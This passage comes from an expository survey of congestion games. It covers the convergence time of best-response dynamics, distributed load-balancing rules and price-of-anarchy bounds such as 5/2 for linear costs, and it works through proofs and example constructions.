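If costs can fall as the load rises, even best responses may need many more moves. Ieong and colleagues construct a symmetric game in which about n/2 players move as a group through a series of about n/8 resources. Each new resource has a high cost for its first user and a low cost for those who follow. The group stays where it is until a player who has lost a low-cost place elsewhere moves to the next resource, and then the group follows her, one player at a time. From that starting point, every sequence of best responses takes on the order of min(nm, n²) moves. They also state a higher lower bound for better responses, on the order of n^(3/2)m, but it holds only for some sequences.

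For 100 players and 50 resources, these formulas give the following numbers. The two lower bounds ignore constant factors.

| Game and type of move | Bound | Number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Any costs, better responses, upper bound | n²m | 500,000 |
| Any costs, better responses, lower bound | n^(3/2)m | 50,000 |
| Any costs, best responses, lower bound | min(nm, n²) | 5,000 |
| Symmetric, non-decreasing costs, best responses, upper bound | n | 100 |

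Ieong and colleagues conjectured that best responses never need more than O(nm) moves. They explained that their potential argument cannot prove this, because a potential falls with every better response. Any bound it gives therefore also applies to sequences of better responses, and some of those are longer than nm.

The conjecture still appears to be open. *The Efficiency of Best-Response Dynamics* (2020) cites n²m as the known bound for general costs, and Bilò and colleagues mention only that convergence is polynomial. They also list as open the question of how long the process can take when each player uses a small fixed number of resources.

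The n-move limit does not hold even for a simple non-monotone cost. In *Convergence of Best-Response Dynamics in Games with Conflicting Congestion Effects*, Feldman and Tamir study identical resources on which each of x users has cost x + B/x, where x is the crowding and B/x is an equal share of a fixed fee B. Best responses can take on the order of n log(n/B) moves to reach equilibrium. If the player with the highest cost among those who can gain always moves next, there are at most 3n/2 − 3 moves in games with at least four players.

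In one such game, B is 12 and eight players start alone on eight resources, each at a cost of 13. Five of them may join a sixth, which makes the loads 6, 1 and 1. One of the two players still alone then joins the other, because sharing with her costs 8 while joining the group of six would cost about 8.7. Two players then move from the group of six to the pair, which makes the loads 4 and 4. There are eight moves in total, but at least one player never moves, so some player moves at least twice.

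The order of moves matters even more when players have different weights. In *Convergence Time to Nash Equilibrium in Load Balancing*, Even-Dar, Kesselman and Mansour count the steps to equilibrium for several kinds of weights and machines. In a later summary in *Fast Convergence of Selfish Rerouting*, Even-Dar and Mansour report that on identical machines, one natural rule for choosing the next player can lead to exponentially many moves and another to a linear number.

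### What random cost tables show

Ieong and colleagues also simulated best responses. They filled a cost table for 12 players and 6 resources at random and started from each of the 6,188 possible load patterns. They tried three orders of moving: highest cost first, taking turns, and random, which they repeated 20 times from each start. Their graph ends at 8 moves, whereas nm is 72 and n²m is 864. Other random tables gave similar results, and the number of moves grew very slowly with the size of the game.

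These runs are good evidence that long sequences are rare among random tables. They provide little evidence for or against the conjecture, since 8 moves is far below both the conjectured bound and the proved one. A random table will almost never contain the precise arrangement of costs needed for the crowd to travel from resource to resource.

Random tables also make equilibrium unusually easy to reach. Suppose all 72 entries are independent draws from one continuous distribution. A load pattern is an equilibrium if no current cost on one resource exceeds the cost of joining another. The chance of this depends only on how many resources are in use. It is 1/6 with one, 1/72 with three and 1/792 with all six. On average, about 42 load patterns are equilibria, so players are seldom far from one. If costs rise with the load and no two entries are equal, only one load pattern is an equilibrium.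 Ieong and colleagues call random tables the most unbiased test of best responses but concede that they may not be typical of practice, where the cost of a road with ten cars is a good guide to its cost with eleven.

### Personal costs and Milchtaich's cycle

Once players have their own cost functions, best responses may never end. Milchtaich gives an example with three players and three resources. Each player has a favourite resource and a fallback, and never uses the remaining one. Player 1 has favourite 3 and fallback 2, player 2 has favourite 1 and fallback 3, and player 3 has favourite 2 and fallback 1. Only the order of each player's costs matters, so we can use these:

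- 1 for being alone on the favourite
- 2 for being alone on the fallback
- 3 for sharing the fallback
- 4 for sharing the favourite

So each player would rather have her favourite resource to herself, but she minds sharing it more than sharing her fallback. In the table, "2, 1, 1" means player 1 is on resource 2 and players 2 and 3 are on resource 1.

| Players 1, 2, 3 are on | Their costs | Move that continues the cycle | Move that would end it |
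|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | 2, 4, 3 | player 1 to resource 3, now pays 1 | player 2 to resource 3 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1, 4, 3 | player 2 to resource 3, now pays 3 | player 3 to resource 2 |
| 3, 3, 1 | 4, 3, 2 | player 3 to resource 2, now pays 1 | player 1 to resource 2 |
| 3, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 1 | player 1 to resource 2, now pays 3 | player 2 to resource 1 |
| 2, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 4 | player 2 to resource 1, now pays 1 | player 3 to resource 1 |
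| 2, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 4 | player 3 to resource 1, now pays 3 | player 1 to resource 3 |

The last move returns the players to the first row. In every row two players want to move, and the cycle continues only if the right one moves first. If the other moves first, all three players end up on their favourites or all three on their fallbacks, and both assignments are equilibria. Milchtaich also shows that a cycle of best responses needs at least three players, although two players can cycle through better responses.

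The escape routes in the last column are instances of a general theorem. Milchtaich proves that from any assignment, some sequence of at most m · n(n + 1)/2 best responses leads to an equilibrium. His proof frees the players one at a time, while those not yet freed stay in place and only add to the loads. When the first k − 1 players are satisfied and player k is allowed to move as well, two chains of moves follow.

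In the first chain, player k moves to her best resource, someone there may move on, and so on, as in the insertion proof. No player moves twice, so this takes at most k moves. The second chain starts from the vacancy player k left behind. Someone may move into it and leave another vacancy, which may attract someone else. During this chain, no load rises above its starting level, except that the first vacancy may be filled again. After a player moves into a vacancy, her cost never rises, and returning to a resource she has left would cost her at least as much as it did when she left. She therefore never returns, and makes at most m − 1 moves. The two chains together take at most k + k(m − 1) = km moves, and summing over k from 1 to n gives the bound.

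A random order of moves therefore reaches an equilibrium with probability 1. Let L = m · n(n + 1)/2, and suppose every player who wants to move has a chance of at least ε > 0 of being next. From any state, some sequence of at most L moves leads to an equilibrium, and the players follow it with probability at least ε^L. The chance that they have not reached an equilibrium after tL moves is at most (1 − ε^L)^t, which shrinks to zero as t grows.

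This bound is nearly useless as an estimate of time. In the three-player game, L is 18, and with ε = 1/3 the bound is an average of about 7 billion moves. But if the next mover is equally likely to be either of the two players who want to move, the cycle lasts two moves on average.

Ackermann and Röglin (2008), in *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics in Player-specific Congestion Games*, look for better estimates. They start with games in which each player chooses between only two resources. Such a game can be drawn as a graph, with resources as points and each player as a line joining two of them. If the graph is a tree, cost functions shared by all players can reproduce every player's preferences, and best responses made in any order end within 2n² moves.

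If the lines form a ring, cycles are possible, and Milchtaich's game is such a ring with three players. In a larger ring of the same kind, the number of players who want to switch to their favourites always equals the number who want to switch away. If players move in random order, the number on their favourites therefore goes up or down by 1 with equal probability until it reaches 0 or n. Starting from n/2, this random walk takes n²/4 moves on average, or 2,500 for 100 players.

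Ackermann and Röglin conjecture that in general games with personal costs, the average number of moves can grow faster than any polynomial. On a ring, a resource with one user too many and a resource with one too few eventually cancel out, and new imbalances never appear. Ackermann and Röglin add groups of extra players that can occasionally create new imbalances. They simulated games with up to 185 such groups (about 171,000 players), starting each run very close to equilibrium, with two users too many on one resource and two too few on another. The average number of moves still grew so steeply that they suspect exponential growth, but they have no proof, and simulations at these sizes cannot rule out a steep polynomial.

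Ackermann and Röglin report a proof for the related case of two-sided markets, where resources also have preferences over players, that a random order of moves can take exponentially long on average to reach equilibrium. By contrast, Takazawa shows that when all resources rank the players the same way, there is always a short sequence of better responses that leads to equilibrium, even with personal costs.

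### When everyone moves at once

So far only one player has moved at a time, which requires some way of taking turns. Without it, too many players can move at once. Suppose 600 players share two resources whose cost equals their load, with 400 on the first and 200 on the second. Each player on the first resource would gain by moving alone, but if all 400 move, the loads become 0 and 600. Then all 600 move to the first resource, and the players keep switching together forever.

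Players can keep oscillating between two resources even when their moves are partly random. Suppose 400 players use one resource and 200 use the other. If each player looks at one of the two at random and moves whenever it is less crowded than her own, about half of the 400 move and the loads become 200 and 400. Berenbrink, Friedetzky and colleagues note in *Distributed Selfish Load Balancing* that this rule tends towards such an oscillation, with loads in the ratio 2 to 1.

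Players have to move with a smaller probability when the difference in load is smaller. Even-Dar and Mansour's rule BALANCE sets this probability so that the expected loads are equal. In the example, each of the 400 players moves with probability 1/4, so about 100 move. If the loads differ by d, about d/2 players should move. The actual number typically differs from d/2 by about √(d/2), which leaves a new difference of about √(2d). A difference of a million shrinks to about 1,400, then 53, then 10. Because each round reduces the difference to roughly its square root, the number of rounds is on the order of log log n. For m identical resources, the expected number of rounds is O(log log n + log m), far below the n or so moves that players may need when they take turns.

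A selfish player has a slight reason to disobey BALANCE. If she is one of the 400 and the other 399 follow the rule, she expects to find 299.25 others on her own resource and 299.75 on the other one, so she would rather stay. Even-Dar and Mansour therefore lower the probability of moving from 1/4 to 99.5/399. Both expectations are then 299.5, and she has no reason to deviate. Rules with this property also converge in O(log log n + log m) rounds. They are harder to compute when there are many resources, and they converge more slowly when players have different weights. Even-Dar and Mansour construct a game with two resources and √n classes of weights in which any such rule needs on the order of √n rounds, because the heavier classes have to even out before the lighter ones can.

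Both rules require each player to know whether her resource is above the average load. Under the rule of Berenbrink and colleagues, she needs to know only two loads. She picks one resource at random and compares its load x with the load y on her own resource. If x is lower by at least 2, she moves with probability 1 − x/y. In the two-resource example, she picks the other resource with probability 1/2 and then moves with probability 1/2, so her overall chance of moving is again 1/4.

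With n players and m resources, the process reaches an equilibrium in expected time O(log log n + m⁴). If m is at most the cube root of n, the loads are already nearly equal after O(log log n) rounds. The last few corrections are slow because players try resources at random. Suppose one resource has two users, one has none and all others have one. Nothing changes until one of the two sharing players tries the empty resource, which takes a number of rounds proportional to m. This lower bound is far below the m⁴ in the upper bound.

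Without the requirement that loads differ by at least 2, the expected time can be exponential in √n. Suppose there are as many players as resources, so that in equilibrium everyone is alone. If the requirement is dropped, a lone player who picks an empty resource always moves there, although she gains nothing. Her old resource becomes empty, and if two such players move to the same resource, there is one more empty resource than before. As long as a few resources are empty, these collisions create new empty resources about as fast as other players fill them.

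*Distributed Selfish Load Balancing with Weights and Speeds* (2011) extends this kind of rule to resources of different speeds, arranged in a network where players can see and reach only neighbouring resources. The time to equilibrium then also depends on how well connected the network is. The process first reaches a state that is an approximate equilibrium if there are enough players. With ten equally fast resources, about 152,000 players are enough to guarantee that nobody in that state could lower her cost by more than 10 per cent.

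## The price of anarchy theorems of Christodoulou and Koutsoupias

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games*, proved that in congestion games where each resource's cost is linear in its load, the social cost of a pure equilibrium is at most 5/2 times the lowest possible, and that no smaller factor holds for all such games. Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein independently proved the same result that year in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*. Both papers cover general congestion games, so their upper bound applies to singleton games too, but their worst examples are not singleton games.

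Earlier results covered different settings. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced the price of anarchy in 1999 for weighted players on parallel links, taking the highest cost as the social cost. Roughgarden and Tardos showed that the ratio is at most 4/3 for linear costs when each player controls a negligible share of the traffic. Suri, Tóth and Zhou bounded the sum of costs in singleton games. The 4/3 bound does not hold for a small number of players, since the running example has a ratio of 5/3.

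### The upper bound

Suppose first that the cost of every resource equals its load. Take any equilibrium and any optimum, meaning an assignment with the lowest social cost. Player i uses the set of resources S_i in the equilibrium and T_i in the optimum. Resource r has load n_r in the equilibrium and o_r in the optimum.

If player i alone switched from S_i to T_i, the load on each resource in T_i would be at most n_r + 1. In an equilibrium this switch doesn't lower her cost, so

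sum over r in S_i of n_r ≤ sum over r in T_i of (n_r + 1).

Now add these inequalities for all players. On the left, resource r appears once for each of its n_r users and contributes n_r². On the right, it appears once for each of the o_r players who use it in the optimum. The result is

sum over all r of n_r² ≤ sum over all r of o_r(n_r + 1).

The left side is the social cost of the equilibrium, C_eq. The right side mixes the loads of the two assignments, and the following lemma separates them. For all non-negative integers α and β,

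β(α + 1) ≤ α²/3 + 5β²/3.

With α = n_r and β = o_r, the lemma gives C_eq ≤ C_eq/3 + 5C_opt/3, where C_opt is the lowest social cost. Subtracting C_eq/3 from both sides and multiplying by 3/2 gives C_eq ≤ (5/2) · C_opt.

To prove the lemma, we multiply its inequality by 3 and move every term to one side. We then need to show that α² − 3αβ + 5β² − 3β ≥ 0.

- If β = 0, the expression is α².
- If β = 1, it is (α − 1)(α − 2), which is negative only when α lies strictly between 1 and 2.
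- If β is at least 2, it equals (α − 3β/2)² + (11β² − 12β)/4, and both terms are non-negative.

The argument extends to costs of the form ak + b with a and b non-negative, which are also called linear in this literature. Multiplying the lemma by a gives the bound for the ak term. For the constant term, b · o_r is at most (5/3)b · o_r + (1/3)b · n_r.

This last step fails if b is negative, even if the cost is positive whenever a resource has at least one user. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) shows that the ratio then has no upper limit. In the running example, if each resource costs Mk − (M − 1), the cost is 1 for a single user and M + 1 for each of two users. The assignment A2, B3, C3 is still an equilibrium, and its social cost is 2M + 3, while the optimum still costs 3. For M = 100, the ratio is about 68.

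### Why whole numbers matter

The lemma is false for α = 1.5 and β = 1, where the left side is 2.5 and the right side is about 2.42. Such loads occur when players have different weights, and the price of anarchy is then higher. Awerbuch and colleagues multiply each player's equilibrium inequality by her weight before adding. With n_r and o_r now standing for total weights, they obtain

sum of n_r² ≤ sum of n_r · o_r + sum of o_r².

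By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of n_r · o_r is at most the square root of C_eq · C_opt. Dividing by C_opt and writing x for the square root of C_eq/C_opt gives x² ≤ x + 1. So x is at most the golden ratio, about 1.618, and C_eq/C_opt is at most its square, about 2.618. This bound is exact for weighted players if the social cost multiplies each player's cost by her weight. When all players have weight 1, the loads are whole numbers, which lowers the bound from 2.618 to 2.5.

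Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis, in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, use "integrality" for a related difference between these games and traffic models with negligible players. A player who switches in these games adds a whole unit to the load of each new resource, whereas a negligible player adds nothing. Without the extra unit, the summed inequality for costs ak + b has only a · n_r · o_r + b · o_r on the right. Since n_r · o_r ≤ n_r²/4 + o_r² for all real numbers, C_eq is at most C_eq/4 + C_opt, which gives the older bound of 4/3.

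### A game that reaches 5/2

The coefficients 1/3 and 5/3 come from two combinations of loads. If we replace the coefficients with unknowns μ and λ, the lemma becomes β(α + 1) ≤ μα² + λβ² and the bound becomes λ/(1 − μ). The case α = β = 1 requires λ + μ ≥ 2, and the case α = 2, β = 1 requires λ + 4μ ≥ 3. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, shows that the best choice makes both of these equalities, which gives μ = 1/3 and λ = 5/3. He also shows that a worst-case game can be built from these loads, with one user on each resource in the optimum and one or two in the equilibrium.

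The example of Christodoulou and Koutsoupias has these loads. With three players, there are six resources, h1 to h3 and g1 to g3, and each resource's cost equals its load.

| Player | Strategy in the optimum | Strategy in the bad equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h1, g1 | g2, h2, h3 |
| 2 | h2, g2 | g3, h3, h1 |
| 3 | h3, g3 | g1, h1, h2 |

In the optimum, no two players share a resource, so each has a cost of 2. If all three use their other strategies, each g has one user and each h has two, so every player has a cost of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. If player 1 alone returns to h1 and g1, she is the third user of h1 and the second user of g1, so her cost is still 3 + 2 = 5. The same holds for the others, so this is an equilibrium, and the ratio of total costs is 15/6 = 5/2. The same ring construction works for any number of players from three upwards. With two players, the exact price of anarchy is 2.

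Awerbuch and colleagues reach the same ratio with four players in a network with points U, V and W. The links from U to V, U to W, V to W and W to V each have a cost equal to their load, and the links back to U have zero cost. One player travels from U to V, one from U to W, one from V to W and one from W to V. If each takes the direct link, the total cost is 4. If each goes through the third point instead, their costs are 3, 3, 2 and 2, for a total of 10. Any player who switched alone to her direct link would have the same cost.

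Neither example is a singleton game, because some strategies contain two or three resources. The upper bound of 5/2 still applies to singleton games, but the two papers do not show that it is tight for them.

In both examples, players are indifferent between their equilibrium and optimal strategies. This must happen whenever the ratio is exactly 5/2, because every inequality in the proof, including each player's equilibrium condition, must then be an equality. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) proves such a result for a wider class of games, in which a planner may charge tolls, and bounds the price of anarchy in terms of the margin by which players prefer their equilibrium strategies. A simple version follows from the proof above. If every player's cost would rise by at least 10 per cent when she switched to her optimal strategy, the left side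 of the summed inequality can be multiplied by 1.1, and the bound falls from 2.5 to about 2.17.

The bound rises if players ignore small savings. If they switch only when they can reduce their cost by more than a factor of 1 + ε, the same calculation gives a bound of 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε) for ε below 2, which is about 2.89 for ε = 0.1. Christodoulou and colleagues find the exact price of anarchy for every ε, including values of 2 or more, where this formula gives no bound.

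### Turning every resource into an identical copy

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias write out their proofs only for resources whose cost equals their load. They justify this by replacing other resources with copies. For example, a resource with cost 3k at load k becomes three resources with cost k, and every strategy that contained the original now contains all three copies. Each copy has the same load as the original, so every player's cost in every assignment stays the same, as do the equilibria and the price of anarchy. If the coefficients of k are fractions, one can first multiply all costs by a common denominator, which doesn't change the ratios between costs.

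Making resources identical therefore does not improve the worst case in general congestion games. Caragiannis, Flammini and colleagues (2010), in *Tight Bounds for Selfish and Greedy Load Balancing*, point out that this reasoning does not apply to singleton games. A player who could use the resource with cost 3k must now use all three copies, so her strategy is no longer a single resource. If players could choose just one copy, a lone player's cost would fall from 3 to 1, and three players could spread out and reduce their costs from 9 each to 1 each. Singleton games with identical resources therefore need separate bounds.

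### Symmetric games and other costs

The table gives the results of the 2005 paper for pure equilibria. A price of anarchy of p^Θ(p) lies between p^(ap) and p^(bp) for some positive constants a and b when p is large.

| Social cost | Game | Linear costs | Polynomial costs of degree p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | symmetric | (5n − 2)/(2n + 1) | p^Θ(p) |
| Sum | general | 5/2 | p^Θ(p) |
| Highest cost | symmetric | between (5n + 1)/(2n + 2) and 5/2 | p^Θ(p) |
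| Highest cost | general | order √n | between order n^(p/(p+1)) and order n |

In a symmetric game, every player could adopt any of the n strategies used in the optimum. The proof averages over these n possible switches instead of using one per player. This gains a little, because a player who switches adds no load to a resource she already uses. With cost equal to load, the summed inequality becomes

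C_eq ≤ ((n − 1)/n) · sum of o_r(n_r + 1) + (1/n) · sum of o_r.

The lemma bounds the first sum, and o_r ≤ o_r² bounds the second, since loads are whole numbers. Solving for C_eq shows that it is at most (5n − 2)/(2n + 1) times the optimal cost. This factor is 1.6 for two players, about 2.29 for ten and about 2.48 for a hundred.

The two-player case can be built with ten resources in two blocks of five. In the optimum, each player uses one block, at a cost of 5. In the bad equilibrium, each player uses two resources alone in each block, and both players use the fifth. Each player's cost is then 1 + 1 + 2 per block, or 8 in total. If a player switched to using one whole block, her cost would be 1 + 1 for the two resources she already used alone there, 2 for the shared one and 2 + 2 for the other player's two, which is again 8.

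This construction isn't a network, and Christodoulou and Koutsoupias left open whether symmetric network games have a lower price of anarchy. Correa, de Jong and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing* that the bound (5n − 2)/(2n + 1) is exact even when all players travel between the same two points. They also studied games in which players choose one after another, each anticipating how later players will respond. This lowers the worst ratio from 8/5 to 7/5 with two players, but with many players the ratio can be much worse, growing at least as fast as √n.

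The bounds are far higher if costs grow faster than linearly. Suppose there are four players and four blocks of four resources, and each user of a resource with load k incurs a cost of k^10. In the optimum, each player uses a different block and has a total cost of 4. In an equilibrium from the 2005 paper, player i uses every resource except the i-th in each block. Each resource then has three users, and each player's cost is 12 · 3^10, or about 709,000, which is more than 177,000 times her cost in the optimum. Switching to a single block would raise her cost to about 1.2 million, because she would become the fourth user of one resource there, at a cost of 4^10.

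Aland and colleagues later replaced the estimate p^Θ(p) with exact values. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games via Best-Responses* (2018) reports that the price of anarchy for weighted players is x^(p+1), where x is the positive solution of (x + 1)^p = x^(p+1). This is the square of the golden ratio for p = 1 and about 9.9 for p = 2. Hao and Michini's *Inefficiency of pure Nash equilibria in network congestion games* (2023) constructs symmetric network games with polynomial costs that are as inefficient as the worst asymmetric ones.

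### The highest cost

The 5/2 bound also holds in symmetric games when the social cost is the highest cost of any player. At equilibrium, the player with the highest cost cannot lower it by switching to any of the n strategies used in the optimum. Adding up these n inequalities shows that n times her cost is at most the sum of o_r(n_r + 1). The lemma bounds this sum by C_eq/3 + 5C_opt/3, which is at most (5/2) · C_opt by the theorem for the sum of costs. C_opt is at most n times the highest cost in the optimum, so dividing by n gives the 5/2 bound.

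In general games, the player with the highest cost may have few alternatives, and the ratio can be of order √n. To see that it is never of larger order, let M be the smallest maximum cost of any assignment, and let T be this player's strategy in an assignment that achieves M. The bound then follows from three facts.

- Her equilibrium cost is at most the sum of n_r over T, plus the number of resources in T. That number is at most M, since each of those resources costs her at least 1.
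- The sum of n_r² over T is at most C_eq, which is at most (5/2) · nM, since the n players pay at most M each in the other assignment.
- By Cauchy–Schwarz, the square of the sum of n_r over T is at most the number of resources in T times the sum of n_r² over T.

Together these bound her cost by M(1 + √(5n/2)).

A road with ten stages shows how the ratio can grow this fast. Each stage has one short link, whose cost equals its load, and nine long links, each with a cost of ten times its load. One traveller crosses every stage, and each stage has nine local players who travel only that stage. If the local players each take a different long link and the traveller takes the short links, each local player has a cost of 10, and the traveller has a cost of 1 per stage, or 10 in total. But everyone using the short links is an equilibrium. Each short link then has ten users, so its cost is 10, the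 same as switching to an empty long link. The traveller's total cost is then 100. With k stages, there are k² − k + 1 players, and the ratio of the highest costs in the two cases is k.

The sum of costs shows little of this, rising only from 910 to 1,000, because the local players have the same cost in both assignments and only one of the 91 players is worse off. A low price of anarchy for the sum therefore does not rule out a high cost for an individual player. For singleton games, the ratio of highest costs was already known to grow more slowly than √n, and Christodoulou and Koutsoupias ask how it changes as strategies become larger.

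### The best equilibrium

A planner who can propose an equilibrium may avoid most of this waste. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005) show in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria* that the price of stability for linear costs lies between about 1.577 and 1.6. The best equilibrium is hard to describe directly, so they bound the cost of an equilibrium with the lowest potential, which is at least the cost of the best one.

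For costs equal to loads, a resource with load k contributes k(k + 1)/2 to the potential. Since the chosen equilibrium's potential is no higher than the optimum's,

C_eq ≤ sum of (o_r² + o_r − n_r).

Adding the summed equilibrium inequality gives

2C_eq ≤ sum of (n_r · o_r + o_r² + 2o_r − n_r).

Another lemma for whole numbers bounds the right side by C_eq/8 + 3C_opt, so C_eq is at most 8/5 of C_opt.

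This proof weights the two inequalities equally. Caragiannis and colleagues instead give the potential inequality a weight of 2√3 − 3, about 0.46, and the equilibrium inequality the remaining 0.54. These weights reduce the upper bound to 1 + 1/√3, about 1.577, which matches the lower bound.

In the game that gives the lower bound, each player has two strategies, and the first is at least as good for her as the second, whatever the others do. If all players use the first, each has a higher cost than if all had used the second. The ratio of these costs can be 1.54 with ten players, and it approaches 1.577 as the number of players grows. A tiny change in the costs makes the first strategy strictly better, so a planner has no other equilibrium to propose.

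When measured by the highest cost, even the best equilibrium can be worse than the optimum by a factor of order √n. The road example shows this if the long links are made slightly more costly, because the short links are then always strictly better and the bad equilibrium is the only one.

### Beyond pure equilibria

The second 2005 paper by Christodoulou and Koutsoupias also extends the 5/2 bound to correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws an assignment from a distribution that everyone knows and tells each player only her own strategy, and no player can lower her expected cost by disobeying. Mixed equilibria are the special case in which the mediator draws each player's strategy independently.

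For mixed equilibria, the first paper proved only a bound of 2.618, because it used a version of the lemma for real numbers. The second paper applies the original lemma to each assignment the mediator might draw. The lemma holds because the loads in each assignment are whole numbers, and taking the average still gives the bound of 5/2.

Roughgarden explains why such extensions work. He calls a game (λ, μ)-smooth if any two assignments s and t satisfy the following condition. Let each player in turn switch alone from her strategy in s to her strategy in t, and add up the costs that the switching players would pay. This total must be at most

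λ · C(t) + μ · C(s),

where C is the social cost. Congestion games with linear costs are (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, as the lemma shows.

If s is an equilibrium, no player gains by switching to her strategy in t, so C(s) is at most this total, which gives the bound λ/(1 − μ). The proof uses the equilibrium condition only for this comparison, and the smoothness condition holds for every s. The bound therefore holds whenever players would not, on average, have done better with their strategies in t.

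This also covers the coarse correlated equilibrium, an even weaker concept in which each player must decide whether to obey the mediator before hearing the recommendation. Roughgarden illustrates it with four players who each choose one of six resources, numbered 0 to 5, whose costs equal their loads. The mediator picks either the even or the odd resources, puts two players on one of the three and one on each of the others, and makes all such assignments equally likely. Each player's expected cost is 3/2, and committing in advance to any fixed resource would not lower it, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to use resource 0 knows that resource 1 is empty and that her cost there would be only 1.

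The bound also holds for players who keep changing their strategies and never reach an equilibrium. Suppose they play the same game repeatedly, and each player's average cost is eventually almost as low as the best single strategy in hindsight would have given her. Several simple learning methods guarantee this. The average social cost is then at most 5/2 times the optimum, plus an error that shrinks towards zero.

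Smoothness also gives a guarantee for players who take turns making best responses, even when they need exponentially many moves to reach an equilibrium. Roughgarden shows that if the next player to move is chosen at random, then with high probability all but polynomially many of the assignments along the way have social cost at most slightly above 5/2 times the optimum. These exceptions need not all come at the beginning, because a best response can raise the social cost.

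Roughgarden proves that for any set of non-decreasing cost functions, the best bound from smoothness equals the price of anarchy for pure equilibria in the class of all congestion games with those costs. Letting players randomise or learn therefore does not worsen the worst case for this class, but it can for smaller classes. In symmetric singleton games with linear costs, for example, the worst mixed equilibria are less efficient than the worst pure ones, so no smoothness proof can give the exact bound for pure equilibria.

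## How wasteful equilibria are when each player uses one resource

In the worst examples for the 5/2 bound, players use bundles of two or three resources. Limiting every player to a single resource lowers the bound for some classes of games but not others. Bilò and Vinci point out that when resources have different linear costs, this restriction lowers the bound only if all players have the same weight and may use every resource.

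### Personal lists and different resources

Suri, Tóth and Zhou proved the 5/2 bound for singleton games with personal lists and linear costs before the general theorem appeared. Caragiannis and colleagues later showed that no smaller bound holds for these games.

To find how wasteful equilibria can be, it is enough to consider games in which each player has at most two resources to choose from. In any game, we can delete all of a player's options except the resource she uses in the worst equilibrium and the resource she uses in the optimum. Both assignments remain possible, and the equilibrium is still an equilibrium. We can then draw the game as before, with resources as points and players as lines.

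The drawing is a tree with its root at level 0. Each resource from level 0 to level k − 1 branches into two, and a chain of k + 1 further resources hangs below each resource on level k. In the bad equilibrium, every player uses the resource at the upper end of her line.

| Level i | Resources on the level | Cost at load x | Users of each in the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to k − 1 | 2^i | (2/3)^i · x | 2 |
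| k to 2k | 2^k | (2/3)^(k−1) · (1/2)^(i−k) · x | 1 |
| 2k + 1 | 2^k | the same as on level 2k | 0 |

Each player would pay exactly the same at the lower end of her line:

- On a level i above k − 1, she pays 2 · (2/3)^i. One level down she would be the third user, at a cost of 3 · (2/3)^(i+1), which is the same number.
- On level k − 1, she pays 2 · (2/3)^(k−1). On level k she would be the second user of a resource that costs (2/3)^(k−1) per user.
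- In a chain, she is alone. The next resource costs half as much per user, but she would be its second user.
- On level 2k, she is alone, and the last resource is empty and has the same cost function.

For k = 1, there are six players. Two share the root at a cost of 2 each, two are alone on level 1 resources at a cost of 1 each, and two are alone on level 2 resources at a cost of 1/2 each, for a total of 7. If all six used their lower resources, nobody would share and the total would be 4, so the ratio is 7/4. In general, the equilibrium costs 15(4/3)^k − (2/3)^(k−1) − 12, and the other assignment costs 6(4/3)^k − 4.

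| k | Players | Equilibrium | Everyone on her lower resource | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 18 | 14 | 6.67 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 254 | 51.0 | 21.3 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 13,310 | 254.3 | 102.5 | 2.48 |

The ratio approaches 15/6 = 5/2. In a large tree, the branching part and the chains each account for about half of the optimal cost. A branching resource has two users in the equilibrium and one in the optimum, so its total cost is four times as high in the equilibrium. A chain resource has one user in both, so its cost is the same. The overall ratio therefore approaches the average of 4 and 1, which is 5/2. The same two combinations of loads determine the general bound.

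The chains raise the cost of the equilibrium without raising that of the optimum. If we replaced each chain with a single empty resource, that resource would need a cost of 2 · (2/3)^(k−1) to keep the players above from moving to it. The cost of the optimum would stay the same, but the cost of the equilibrium would no longer include the chain players' costs, and the ratio would approach only 2.

The construction requires multiplying cost functions by arbitrary constants. Bilò and Vinci prove that whenever a class of cost functions allows this scaling, restricted singleton games are as inefficient in the worst case as general congestion games. The result also holds for approximate equilibria.

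### Identical resources

If all resources have the same linear cost function, the tree construction no longer applies, and the price of anarchy falls to about 2.012. Suri, Tóth and Zhou gave the lower bound, using a construction that arranges the resources in layers. A small version has 64 players and 65 resources, and each resource's cost equals its load.

| Layer | Resources | Users of each in the equilibrium | Total cost of the layer |
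|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 48 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

Each player's alternative is a resource one layer down, and no two players have the same alternative. If a player on a resource with load i moved, she would join i − 1 others, so her cost would still be i. If everyone moved, each player would be alone and the total cost would fall from 124 to 64, a ratio of 1.94. Larger versions add layers with higher loads and let two or more players share a fuller resource in the optimum as well, and their ratio rises to 2.012067.

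Suri, Tóth and Zhou proved an upper bound of 1 + 2/√3, about 2.155. To close the gap between this and the lower bound, Caragiannis and colleagues study what the worst games must look like. A resource with one user in both the equilibrium and the optimal assignment adds 1 to both totals, which lowers the ratio, so a worst-case game should have few such resources.

Suppose player A uses such a resource in the equilibrium and player B uses it in the optimum. We delete the resource and replace A and B with a single player who takes B's place in the equilibrium and A's place in the optimum. Both totals fall by 1, so the ratio rises. The new player's cost is at most 2, since otherwise B would have moved to the deleted resource, so she has no reason to leave unless her alternative is empty. We therefore need to consider only games in which each such resource is linked to an empty one. Treating the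 two resources together in the summed equilibrium inequality gives a bound of about 2.055.

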